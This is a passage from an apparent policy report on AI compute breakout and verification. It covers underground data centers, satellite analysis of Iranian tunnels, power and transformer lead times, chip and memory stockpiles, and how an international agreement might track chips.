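A project in the United States aims to save that time in another way. Traysar, which develops underground infrastructure for the American military, has built a truck-mounted drilling platform called Terminus. It has joined with Armada, a maker of portable data centers, to study how to put AI computing underground quickly, according to *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026), on the Russian trade site ServerNews. The companies want to link many buried sites into a "Sovereign AI Grid" so that no important task depends on a single site.

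This is still a plan, and the companies have not announced a buried data center. Armada's two largest modules draw 1.77 and 10 megawatts. At the Torus units' power use per chip, they could run about 850 and 4,800 chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips would therefore take 118 of the smaller modules or 21 of the larger. A drill that fits on a truck may suit shafts for small military systems better than pits for 10-megawatt modules, and each module would still need power and cooling. But if the method worked at scale, limits on spare tunnels would be much less useful, because a state could start digging after it decided to break out and finish before its power supply was ready.

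### Judging tunnels from outside

Iran's two tunnel complexes in the mountains south of Natanz are a useful example for anyone who has to judge a rival's tunnels. Outside analysts have had to interpret them almost entirely from satellite images. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, had visited neither complex when Albright and Burkhard (2025), in *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes*, reported that Iran was enclosing both within one security perimeter.

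Iran built the smaller complex in 2007 and has never explained it. The complex appeared idle for more than a decade. Around 2020 Iran slowly began to use it again, and from September 2023 it greatly strengthened security at the entrances. It also added alcoves, which might house utilities for the main tunnel. In August 2025, two months after the American and Israeli attacks, crews were covering the entrances and alcoves with thick concrete slabs and burying them in soil.

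Albright and colleagues suspect that Iran moved enriched uranium into this complex during the war. A satellite photographed a truck leaving the area on June 18, 2025, four days before the American strikes, but the picture could not show what the truck had delivered, if anything. The later changes to the entrances may protect the tunnels from bombs, make it harder for inspectors to get in, or both.

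The 2007 complex would reasonably have seemed abandoned in 2015, but most of the digging was long finished when Iran wanted to use it. An idle tunnel can remain useful as a preparation for many years at little cost, and satellite images will show almost nothing during that time.

### Pickaxe Mountain

The larger complex lies under Pickaxe Mountain, about 2 kilometers from Natanz. In 2020, after suspected Israeli sabotage destroyed a centrifuge workshop on the surface, Iran announced that it would build a replacement underground. By January 2022, Albright, Burkhard and Hannah had concluded in *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* that the new halls would be deeper than Fordow's and might have much more floor space than the workshop they would replace. The possible extra space raised the question of whether Iran also meant to enrich uranium there.

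CSIS has followed the work with synthetic aperture radar, which sends pulses to the ground from orbit and records how strongly they bounce back. It works at night and through cloud. Flat, undisturbed desert looks dark, while buildings, walls and graded roads look bright, so a comparison of images from different dates shows where crews have been active. CSIS combined six years of radar data with ordinary satellite photographs and found three phases:

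- From 2020 to April 2024, Iran carried out heavy construction, and the images show a lot of newly exposed soil.
- From April 2024 to January 2026 the site changed less, apart from some work on the perimeter and entrances in late 2025.
- From January 2026, every road was in heavy use at once. Radar reflections grew stronger while the amount of bare soil fell, and photographs from July show new concrete on the roads and entrances and crews removing spoil.

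CSIS takes the third phase to mean that Iran had mostly stopped digging and was probably building inside. Analysts can use satellite images to distinguish excavation from fitting out, but they probably can't learn much more from them. That distinction would help a rival estimate how many months remain before a tunnel is ready.

The worked example assumed 30 months for a tunnel. The first phase at Pickaxe lasted over three years, and more than two years after it ended, CSIS still saw no sign that the site could enrich uranium. Iran was under sanctions and may not have been hurrying, so a richer state could well be faster, but 30 months still does not look like an exaggeration.

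The volume of a spoil heap shows roughly how much rock was dug out of a tunnel. The James Martin Center, a research group, used three large spoil mounds at Pickaxe and other satellite data to estimate that the facility was 80 to 100 meters deep, according to an Associated Press report carried by UNB. CSIS warns against relying on such estimates. A tunnel that slopes down produces as much spoil as a level one of the same size. The heap also does not show whether the rock came from one broad hall or from many narrow passages, and only the hall would suit rows of computers. Lair instead uses elevation maps, which give the height of rock above a tunnel if it runs straight in from its entrance. That method is better for depth, but it depends on a guess about the tunnel's course. Once crews begin to flatten the spoil or truck it away, as they did at Pickaxe in 2026, observers can no longer measure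 its original volume.

Experts have also drawn different conclusions from similar images. CSIS wrote that Iran sped up its excavation at Pickaxe between June and September 2025. Albright and colleagues looked at images from the same months and saw the late stages of an existing project, with no acceleration. Parties to a treaty could easily disagree in the same way about whether a state had sped up its digging.

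The contents of the tunnels are even less certain. In July, Norman, Peled and Ward (2026) reported in *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* that Israeli intelligence had concluded that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe after the 2025 war. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this, but it found reasons to doubt that the site was ready for enrichment, since it saw only construction vehicles and no increase in internal security. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Institute for Science and International Security found one probable ventilation shaft and some power lines, and doubted that these were enough to support enrichment.

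Utilities would be a better sign of a data center. A hall with 107,000 AI chips needs 222 megawatts of power and has to shed as much heat. An observer who saw only one shaft and a modest power line could therefore rule out such a hall for the time being, but not the possibility that a state had stored chips there.

Inspectors could settle many of these questions in a day. In September 2025 Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that satellite pictures alone could not show what was happening at Pickaxe and called for the IAEA to check, but his government kept the inspectors out. A year later the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, still had no "concrete information" about activities there, although images showed movement around the site, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026).

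### A freeze that did not mention construction

On June 17, 2026, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war that had begun in February. Under paragraph 9, Iran was to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program" until the two sides reached a final deal, according to the text that NPR (2026) published. The United States promised in return to impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces to the region. The clause doesn't mention tunnels, construction or Pickaxe Mountain.

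CSIS found that construction at Pickaxe continued at a high rate while the memorandum was in force. In early July the Institute for Science and International Security reported vehicles on the roads to the western entrances and said that the status quo "should prohibit construction at any nuclear related facility" (quoted by Israel National News). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, argued that any reasonable reading of the clause ruled out further building (FDD, 2026). Fortune (2026) carried a similar view, that the negotiators wanted Iran to make no further advances.

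That is probably what the American side intended, but the status quo of a program can mean either the equipment it has now or the course it is on now. Under the second reading, Iran could continue work on the tunnel complex that its program had under construction in June 2026. Iran could also argue that an unfinished tunnel was not yet part of its nuclear program, since it says that no nuclear activity is taking place at Pickaxe. That argument is weak because Iran itself announced a centrifuge plant there in 2020, but it would be much stronger for an empty tunnel with no announced purpose.

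The memorandum offered no quick way to resolve the question. Paragraph 12 said only that the parties would set up a mechanism to monitor compliance. The parties agreed on June 22 to form working groups on monitoring and disputes, but the ceasefire broke down before the end of the month, according to Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. Grossi said inspections would go ahead, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said they would have to wait for the final agreement.

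The memorandum was an emergency measure between countries at war, and its drafters overlooked the most visible preparation in the country. A negotiated treaty would surely be more detailed, but a vulnerability agreement that only froze the "status quo" of AI compute would invite the same dispute over every half-finished tunnel. To avoid that, its drafters would have to say whether digging, concrete work and cable installation may continue, and at which sites.

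### A new site, seen early

In late November 2026, President Trump said that the United States would "absolutely" hit Pickaxe if it attacked Iran again, but that it had not recently seen any real activity there. By then analysts were watching the site north of Isfahan where crews had abandoned their first tunnels. The site is near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan's nuclear complex and Pickaxe, according to *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026).

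Land clearing began between December 7 and 12, 2025, according to satellite images described in The Jerusalem Post's *Satellite images show fast construction of underground Iran facility*. Excavation was visible by April. On November 24 there were at least four active tunnel entrances, and Iran had begun a security barrier that will probably enclose 12,000 acres. Lair estimates that some of the tunnels could be 150 meters deep, or over 200 if they turn toward the center of the mountain.

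Lair's analysis appeared on November 19, more than eleven months after the clearing began, though a Twitter user had noticed the site first. Governments may have known much earlier, but for anyone who depends on public analysis, the delay was about as long as the 12 months that a state with a tunnel and power would need to break out in the worked example.

The purpose remains unclear. Lair thinks it is a missile base, because the entrances resemble those at other Iranian bases, but is waiting to see the surface buildings such bases usually have, such as garages and halls for checking missiles. The Institute also considers a military use likely and does not rule out a nuclear one. A tunnel for AI chips would look much the same at this stage. Its coolers would probably appear when the state had only months of work left, so a rival wanting an earlier sign would have to look for a power supply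 much larger than the site's stated use could explain.

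## Judging spare power and cooling capacity

The worked example allowed 36 months for a power supply, 6 more than for the tunnel. An American company that has to queue for power would now probably wait longer. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (June 2026) called power the main constraint on building data centers and estimated that about 60 percent of the American capacity planned for 2027 was stalled.

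### Why electricity sets the pace

A large data center usually gets electricity from a high-voltage transmission line. The utility first studies whether the grid can carry the extra load, and it may have to build new lines. A substation at the site then lowers the voltage, using made-to-order transformers that can weigh hundreds of tons. An owner who doesn't want to wait for the grid can install gas turbines, but these also have a waiting list.

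Developers in some American regions wait up to seven years for a grid connection, according to CSIS's *Large Load Reform*. In Northern Virginia, the best-known case, the utility Dominion Energy warned in 2024 that new loads above 100 megawatts could wait that long, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups*. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* now gives seven years as the average there. Either the queue has grown or the magazine has reported a maximum as an average, so it is safer to treat seven years as the top of the range.

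Estimates of the wait for a transformer differ, partly because they cover different sizes. A mid-2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reported by Power Magazine, found average American waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect a power plant to the grid. In May 2026 pv magazine (2026) cited analysts at PwC who put the longest waits at four years. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives shorter waits of more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 months for the largest, and forecasts a lot of new factory capacity in 2026. Two to three years seems a fair estimate for a large unit.

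Sources agree more closely about gas turbines. Mitsubishi Power's regional head gave delivery times of five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). GE Vernova's backlog grew from 100 to 116 gigawatts in one quarter, and by July the company was taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). S&P Global reported that Siemens Energy had some capacity left in 2029 and 2030, and that its customers were paying extra for earlier delivery.

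If a state needs 30 months to dig a tunnel and can arrange power at the same time, having power ready in advance saves nothing if power would take 24 months, but it saves 30 months if power would take 60, and 54 months if it would take 84. At current American waits for power, having power ready usually saves more time than having a tunnel ready.

But these are waits for ordinary customers. A government in a hurry could order the utility to connect its site first, and could take turbines meant for other buyers. The US Defense Production Act already lets the president put defense orders ahead of commercial ones. The government could also redirect electricity from the exposed data centers it was emptying. The owner of the frontier facility built in about 4 months clearly found power without waiting years for the utility. A rival should therefore treat the commercial wait as an upper limit on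 how long a government would need. The lower limit is the time crews need to build a line and install the equipment, which is probably closer to one or two years than to seven for a large site without existing connections.

### How much spare electricity the United States and China have

Average waits for Chinese projects are less well documented, and the American figures are a poor guide to them. State-owned companies run China's grid, so the government can easily move one project ahead of the rest. China is also a major source of critical inputs for power equipment, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Both facts suggest shorter waits in China, but they don't show how much shorter.

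The two countries' spare generating capacity is easier to compare. By official statistics, China had about 3,350 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2024, and its demand peaked at about 1,500 gigawatts the following summer. The United States had a little over 1,200 gigawatts and a peak of about 760. These totals can overstate spare capacity because they include wind and solar plants, which may be producing little when demand is highest. Without them, China had roughly 1,950 gigawatts, about 450 (30 percent) above its peak demand, and the United States had roughly 950, about 190 (25 percent) above its peak.

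Both margins overstate the spare power available, because some plants are always under repair and a surplus in one province or state may not reach another. China is also adding capacity much faster than the United States. In 2024 it added about 430 gigawatts, mostly wind and solar, equal to a third of all US generating capacity.

China's lead matters a great deal in a race to add tens of gigawatts of compute, but much less in a breakout. The 107,000-chip hall in the Gui'an estimate would need 222 megawatts, about 0.1 percent of the American margin. Either country could easily generate that much, so the delay comes from delivering the power to the site.

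### Four forms of spare capacity

"Spare capacity" can mean a surplus on the wider grid, an unused connection at one site, generators, or a finished building with power but no chips. The table shows how much time each saves a state that already has a tunnel, based on the durations in the worked example.

| Form of spare capacity | Months saved, with a tunnel ready | Use at a hardened site |
|---|---|---|
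| Surplus on the wider grid | 0 | None until a line reaches the site |
| Unused connection | 36 if beside the tunnel | Full supply |
| Generators | Up to 36 | Full supply while fuel lasts |
| Powered building with cooling and racks | 45 if underground, 0 if on the surface | Only the chips are missing |

If the wider grid has surplus power, the state doesn't have to build a power station, but it still has to wait for a connection. Every country needs such a surplus to get through heat waves, so a treaty could hardly limit it.

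An unused connection means that the transformers are in place and the site is allowed to draw more power than it does. Its value depends on location, since a substation 200 kilometers from the tunnel is little help. Spare capacity can also be reserved before any equipment exists. pv magazine reports that some American firms now buy production slots for transformers before they have settled on a site. The transformer shortage is enough to explain these purchases, but a slot saves its owner years of waiting wherever the transformer is installed, and satellites can't photograph it.

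Backup generators are easier to move. A typical large diesel unit produces 2 or 3 megawatts and fits on a trailer, so a state could take about a hundred of them from its exposed data centers and drive them to the tunnel. Keeping them fueled would be harder. At roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, generating 222 megawatts would take about 1.3 million liters of diesel a day, or nearly 40 tanker loads. Diesel might suffice for a few weeks while crews finish a power line, but a training run can last for months. Gas turbines supplied by a pipeline don't depend on fuel deliveries, so a new pipeline to a mountain would be a more worrying sign than a yard full of diesel generators. Treaty drafters would also have to specify how long compute must be able to run before it counts toward breakout. Otherwise the parties could argue over whether a hall with two weeks of fuel counted.

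A finished building on the surface doesn't help a state harden its compute, but it is very useful for dispersing it. A state with fifty modest finished buildings around the country could fill them as fast as it could move chips. If the buildings were underground, the state would be within 3 months of breakout.

Finished halls go out of date, though. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027. New chips increasingly need liquid cooling, and Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, doubt that the necessary overhaul is practical in many existing data centers. A state that reuses a hall fitted out in 2022 may therefore save only the time needed to get a power connection, which doesn't age in the same way.

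### What stays outside the rock

Even if the chips are underground and the last few kilometers of power line are buried cable, the substation at the other end normally stands in the open. An attacker would aim for its transformers, because a destroyed transformer can take years to replace, while a broken overhead line is often back in service within days. A spare transformer kept in the tunnel would shorten both the preparation for a breakout and the outage after a strike.

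Putting the generators inside the hill would add more heat. A diesel generator turns about 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so producing 222 megawatts would release 330 megawatts of heat on top of the 222 from the chips. The engines would also need a large supply of air and somewhere to send their exhaust. A small nuclear reactor needs no air, but it gives off even more heat for the same electricity.

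Heat outlets must stay open while the chips run, because a sealed hall at full load would overheat within minutes. Air intakes must also stay open for the staff and any engines. An attacker who hit these openings, as American bombers did at Fordow, would have to return whenever the owner repaired them. How often the attacker had to return would depend on how many separate lines, transformers and coolers the site had, so duplicating equipment, which is ordinary practice, has far more military value at a buried site than at an exposed one.

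### Chips without buildings at Microsoft

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was asked on the Bg2 podcast in late 2025 about the chance of a glut of compute. He answered that the biggest issue was power, specifically the ability to finish buildings near power fast enough. Without that, he said, "you may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory", and he added that this was his problem at the time. He said he lacked "warm shells to plug into", meaning empty data centers that already have power and water. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* refers to all the AI chips in Microsoft's inventory, which is more than Nadella said.

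Nadella's remark is about finished buildings in the right places, and it leaves open whether the country had enough electricity overall. He didn't say how many chips were waiting, or for how long. He also runs a company that is spending heavily on AI, so he would much rather talk about a shortage than a glut. Still, his claim is consistent with the waits for connections and transformers.

If the industry is short of powered buildings, an owner who leaves one empty is giving up a lot of money. A building that is empty for a few months could be waiting for late chips. If it is still empty after two years, while customers are queuing for space, an inspector could reasonably ask what it was for. This test would stop working if the shortage ended, because empty buildings would then be common.

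### The US Army's offer of land

On November 19, 2026, the Army invited companies to lease land at nine bases for power plants and data centers. The leases run for 25 years and can be extended, and bids are due by January 18, 2027 (Cook 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). The Army prefers a power plant and a data center together. It will accept a power plant alone, but a proposal for only a data center "will not be considered" (solicitation quoted in Wilkins 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). If the public grid fails, the project must restore the base's electricity within an hour and keep it on for at least 14 days.

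A Chinese analyst might find this alarming, since it would put large independent power supplies on guarded government land. J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) adds that the Army's first preference is for "hardened, physically isolated campuses" built to ICD 705. Cook and Wilkins don't mention this preference. ICD 705 is an American intelligence standard for protecting rooms that hold secret information against intruders and eavesdropping, so "hardened" probably doesn't mean protected against bombs. Four of the nine bases are depots or arsenals, which often have earth-covered munitions bunkers, but these are small and shallow and would not stop a heavy penetrating bomb.

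There are good ordinary explanations for the offer. Cook reports that new Pentagon rules will require most bases to run for three months without outside supplies. A private power plant would help meet that requirement at someone else's expense. According to DefenseScoop, the Army said in an earlier round that it wanted to "maximize" its financial return. The Air Force, which has a similar program, says in Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* that the data centers will mainly serve commercial customers and that it does not promise to use them. Refusing bids for data centers alone also makes sense because the local grid may have no spare power.

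Whatever the motive, the offer would be a hedging preparation if it shortened breakout time, but it can't do so yet. In the first round, the Army asked for at least 100 megawatts of on-site power and a plan to supply the full data center within five years of signing the lease, according to Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy. On a similar schedule, the November projects would reach full size in the early 2030s. A treaty inspector would then want to know which of them had a power plant but no data center. In June, the Army invited bids for power plants alone at seven other installations, as Govly's *Army Solicitation for Long-Term Leases to Develop Commercial Power Generation Facilities* (2026) shows. If those plants sell their power to the base and the public grid, the lack of a data center would not be suspicious.

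### When spare capacity is hard to explain

Data centers keep a lot of idle equipment for reliability. A fully fault-tolerant data center duplicates everything, including power, cooling and AI hardware, according to the American Security Project. An inspector who finds twice as much power equipment as the load requires is therefore seeing a precaution against failure.

Growth accounts for more of the spare capacity. Developers build in phases and often request the power connection for the finished site at the start. Inspectors can check this explanation by returning later, because the unused share should shrink as new halls open. If that share is unchanged after five years and no one is building, growth is no longer a good explanation.

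Speculative requests for power involve no equipment. In April 2026, large loads asking to connect to the Texas grid totaled about 410 gigawatts, according to Electrical Contractor. That is nearly five times the grid's 2023 peak demand, and most of it will surely never be built. Proposals for on-site power are only slightly firmer. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of it at data centers and are building 5.6, or 8 percent, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of an IEA report. A limit should therefore count installed equipment and perhaps firm orders, but not requests.

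The first two explanations suggest a simple test:

*unexplained power = power the site can draw or generate − 2 × (present load + load under contract)*

Suppose a records archive in an old mine uses 2 megawatts, has no other customers and has a 250-megawatt substation. The test leaves 246 megawatts unexplained, enough to run the 107,000-chip hall. A surface campus with 100 megawatts running, 200 under contract and 600 megawatts of equipment has nothing unexplained. But the test is generous, because half of that campus's equipment is spare, and those 300 megawatts are enough to run the hall too. A state could also sign sham contracts.

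Judging spare power therefore has to take location into account. Extra megawatts matter most near protected space, and "near" should mean close enough for crews to connect the two while others install the cooling and racks. In the worked example, crews would have 9 months to do this, which might be enough for a cable of several kilometers. A strict limit that applied only within that distance would not affect most of the power industry.

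It would still catch some innocent sites, because developers like to reuse the large power connections that closed factories leave behind. J News Network reports that one company has proposed a 10-gigawatt campus on and around a former uranium-enrichment plant in Ohio. Cooling equipment can help distinguish innocent sites from suspicious ones. A power plant with no data center can sell its electricity to the grid, but no one nearby is likely to want 200 megawatts of cooling. For example, large coolers would be very hard to explain outside a tunnel that is said to hold paper records.

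Even that test would miss pumped-storage plants. They pump water uphill when electricity is cheap and let it run back through turbines when it is expensive, and many have their machinery in a cavern deep inside a mountain. Their grid connections can bring in a gigawatt or more to run the pumps. China's Fengning plant, north of Beijing, has a capacity of 3.6 gigawatts. The reservoirs could cool a data hall without coolers that a satellite could see. The turbines take up the existing cavern, so a state would have to dig another hall nearby, but it would not have to wait for power.

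## Judging stockpiles of chips and other equipment

A state that already runs a large AI cluster can break out without spare chips by moving the ones it has. In the worked example, the move took 3 months. If packing and transport account for 2 of those months, storing chips at the tunnel in advance would save that time, whatever else the state had prepared. The saving is small compared with 30 months of digging, but a stockpile has other advantages.

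A state with a stockpile of equipment can fill its tunnel while the exposed site keeps running. It loses no research time, and the exposed site's heat and power use look normal to a rival throughout. A state that instead moves its whole cluster at once loses three months of research. If it moves the cluster in three batches, each out of service for a month, it loses the equivalent of one month.

Moving a working cluster is also conspicuous. The 107,000 chips in the Gui'an estimate would fill about 2,200 racks, or 220 trucks at ten racks each. If the move took 3 months, about 17 trucks a week would leave a site that rivals watch closely. A state that built up a stockpile over two years would need only two trucks a week, and the trucks could come straight from a port or factory.

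Stored chips may also survive a strike on the exposed site. Chips in boxes need no power or cooling, so a state could keep them in an old bunker that would be useless as a data hall, and an attacker would have no coolers or substation to hit. The state couldn't use the chips until it had a powered hall, but they would replace some of those it lost, and some of the lost production if the attacker had bombed its chip factories.

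### The other parts of a cluster

A state that relies on stockpiled chips must also have bought matching switches and cables, which it would already have if it moved a working cluster.

Memory is the scarcest part of an AI chip. Each chip is a package that contains one or more *dies*, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, next to stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) that supply them with data. A die is useless without memory. According to Epoch AI, even Nvidia, which gets more HBM than any other company, is cutting the memory in its flagship chip for 2027 because of cost and short supply.

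Network switches join the chips into one machine. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) that it believed the Chinese company Huawei was having switches made in Taiwan through shell companies and stockpiling them. SemiAnalysis gave no quantity.

| Part | Supply in late 2026 | How a stored part ages |
|---|---|---|
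| High-bandwidth memory | Scarce worldwide, and US rules bar its sale to China | Fits only certain chips |
| Network switches | Harder for China to obtain than for the United States | Suits one or two generations of chips |
| Cooling units | Probably available within months | Slowly, unless new chips need a different kind of cooling |
| Large transformers | Two to three years' wait | Hardly at all |

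A transformer is therefore the best item on this list to stockpile. A stockpile of chips without memory or switches may look alarming but be of little use.

### Huawei's processors and memory

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, built up the best-documented stockpiles. US sanctions cut it off in 2020 from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it kept buying through shell companies. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025) reports that, according to US officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B chip and Huawei now had all of them. The newer Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, and about a quarter of the packages fail during assembly, so 2 million dies would yield about 750,000 finished chips.

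Six months later, Patel and colleagues estimated the total at more than 2.9 million dies. The extra 900,000 would be enough for nearly 340,000 more chips, or three clusters of the size in the Gui'an estimate. Outside analysts disagreed by that much about the industry's most closely studied stockpile, though TSMC's records could presumably show the correct number.

The memory came mostly from Samsung of South Korea, and Chinese buyers obtained it legally. The United States announced controls on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 11.4 million HBM stacks to China, 7 million of them in that month alone, and that other suppliers brought the total to 13 million. The buyers had months of warning because the plan had leaked. CSIS dates the leak to August, while IFP's *The H20 Problem* puts it nearly six months before the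 controls.

Epoch AI has estimated how much of this was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Allowing for a fifth of the packages failing:

*(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks used*

That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up these stacks during 2026. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of the year.

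Huawei's motive was almost certainly to keep selling chips under sanctions. CSIS's industry sources said Huawei had bought enough memory for at least a year's production, and it then used nearly three-quarters of its share in little more than a year. A government that wanted a reserve for a breakout would have kept the memory unused. China has also passed up chances to build a larger reserve. Lohn told a congressional commission in April 2026 that China had bought none of the American AI chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale, apparently because it preferred to support its own chipmakers even if that meant shortages (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026).

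### The position in late 2026

Market reports fit the estimate that the foreign memory is nearly gone. The 910C had sold out in China by August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that in September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its new Ascend 950DT, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites reports from The Information that by November Huawei had told some customers to find their own memory, and that a Shenzhen broker said the price of one unit of HBM3E, an advanced type, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The reports from The Information depend heavily on anonymous dealers.

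Chinese factories have not filled the gap. The memory maker CXMT is producing HBM3E only in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 included 240,000 Ascend chips with Chinese-made HBM. That now looks optimistic, because Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* on November 25 that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. Yet Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name without saying who makes it. Possible sources include smuggling and leftover stock.

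A shortage on the market doesn't rule out a government reserve. Countries keep emergency oil in storage when fuel is expensive, and a state could do the same with memory chips. Nothing published suggests that China has such a reserve, but these reports would look much the same if it had one.

### Machines bought ahead of controls

Chinese firms also stocked up on the machines that make chips. The United States often announces controls months before its allies follow, if they follow at all, and Patel and colleagues describe Chinese buyers rushing to order years' worth of equipment in the meantime. CXMT did this in 2024 because it expected sanctions that never came.

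Two other Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, bought American machines after telling the sellers they would make only older kinds of chip. They had too few customers to use all the machines, and some never ran. CSIS's source described the approach as "buy everything you can, while you can". In early 2025 the firms completed the sale of the equipment to SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, which needed it to make more of the kind of chips that the controls were meant to keep China from making.

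These machines were closer to a hedging preparation than Huawei's memory stockpile was, because they had a stated civilian use, stood idle, and then removed a bottleneck at short notice. They would not shorten the 48 months in the worked example, because a state that can move its chips doesn't need to make new ones. They would help after a strike if the state had kept them away from the factories its rival bombed.

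### How a stock ages

Chips lose value in storage because newer ones are better. If performance per chip doubles every *d* years, then a chip that is *t* years old does this fraction of a new chip's work:

*value of a stored chip = 2^(−t/d)*

Huawei's published plans give a value for *d*. The Ascend 950 went into mass production in early 2026, and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is supposed to have four times its performance. That is two doublings in about 2.8 years, so *d* is about 1.4 years. A state that stored 100,000 chips for three years would then have the equivalent of about 23,000 new ones (100,000 × 2^(−3/1.4)).

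Huawei may not meet this plan, because it would have to get most of the improvement from larger dies and packages, which fail more often in production. However, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye 2026) reports that Huawei showed a faster schedule in September 2026. CSIS gives a slower rate, the traditional rule that performance per dollar doubles about every two years. At that rate (*d* = 2), the 100,000 chips would be worth about 35,000 new ones.

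Holding a stock of chips for a long time is expensive because the chips lose value as they age. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. At the two-year rate, their owner would lose about $2 billion in three years without earning anything from the chips, which few companies would choose to do. A state could avoid most of the loss by rotating its stock, putting new chips into storage and sending the oldest into service. If no chip stayed in storage longer than six months, the stock would be worth nearly 90 percent as much as the same number of new chips.

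The loss is greater in a tunnel with limited cooling. Tencent's tunnels at Gui'an can cool about 12,000 modern chips. If the state filled them with three-year-old chips that drew the same power, it would get the work of about 2,700 new ones. (New chips usually draw more power, so the real difference would be smaller.)

Stockpiled components can also become obsolete suddenly when a new chip needs different ones. Huawei's stored memory was mostly in 16-gigabyte stacks, which suit the 910C, but Epoch AI notes that the 950DT needs stacks of at least 24 gigabytes. Any of those 16-gigabyte stacks left in 2026 could be used only in the older 910C.

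The formula compares old chips with new ones, which is the right comparison in a race. But a chip in storage can still do as much computing as on the day it was made, and better algorithms let it accomplish more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, cites an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate it falls by a factor of 27 in three years, so if a dangerous model needs 2.7 million chips today, 100,000 of the same chips would be enough by then. An agreement that discounted old chips because of their age could therefore leave a state with more than enough of them to cross a fixed threshold of dangerous ability.

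### How proposals would count chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Hidden data centers are hard to find, and several small ones can train a model together. Chips come from a few factories, so inspectors can follow them from there. The argument is even stronger for stockpiles, because a search for data centers would miss chips that are in storage.

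One proposed method is to count the chips on an agreed date, using owners' declarations and inspections, and then monitor them. Inspectors could visit each site and install cameras to check that no chips leave. This could start immediately but requires access to the buildings.

Alternatively, a chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from that server. This reveals less to the inspectors, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers. A bill in Congress would require similar checks on exported American chips. Lohn supports such checks but accepts that smugglers may find ways around them.

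Location checks of this kind are poorly suited to a vulnerability agreement. Signals travel about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so an error of a tenth of a millisecond in the round trip shifts the chip's estimated position by 10 kilometers. That is accurate enough to show which country a chip is in, but not whether it is under a mountain or beside it. A chip in a box has no power and can't respond. At most, remote checks could identify chips that have stopped responding, which inspectors would then have to check in person.

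The draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose goes further by gathering chips into monitored sites and forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together elsewhere. An H100-equivalent is computing performance equal to that of one H100 chip. The draft is meant to stop the development of superintelligence, but gathering chips in a few known places would also help keep them exposed. The limit would need to be paired with a national cap, because a state could otherwise keep 100,000 H100-equivalents in 6,250 separate storerooms.

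The draft combines sales records, intelligence, whistleblowers, monitoring of electricity use and inspections on demand to find undeclared chips. Electricity use would reveal only chips that are running, so the best leads on a hidden stockpile would probably be an employee who reports it or a gap in the sales records.

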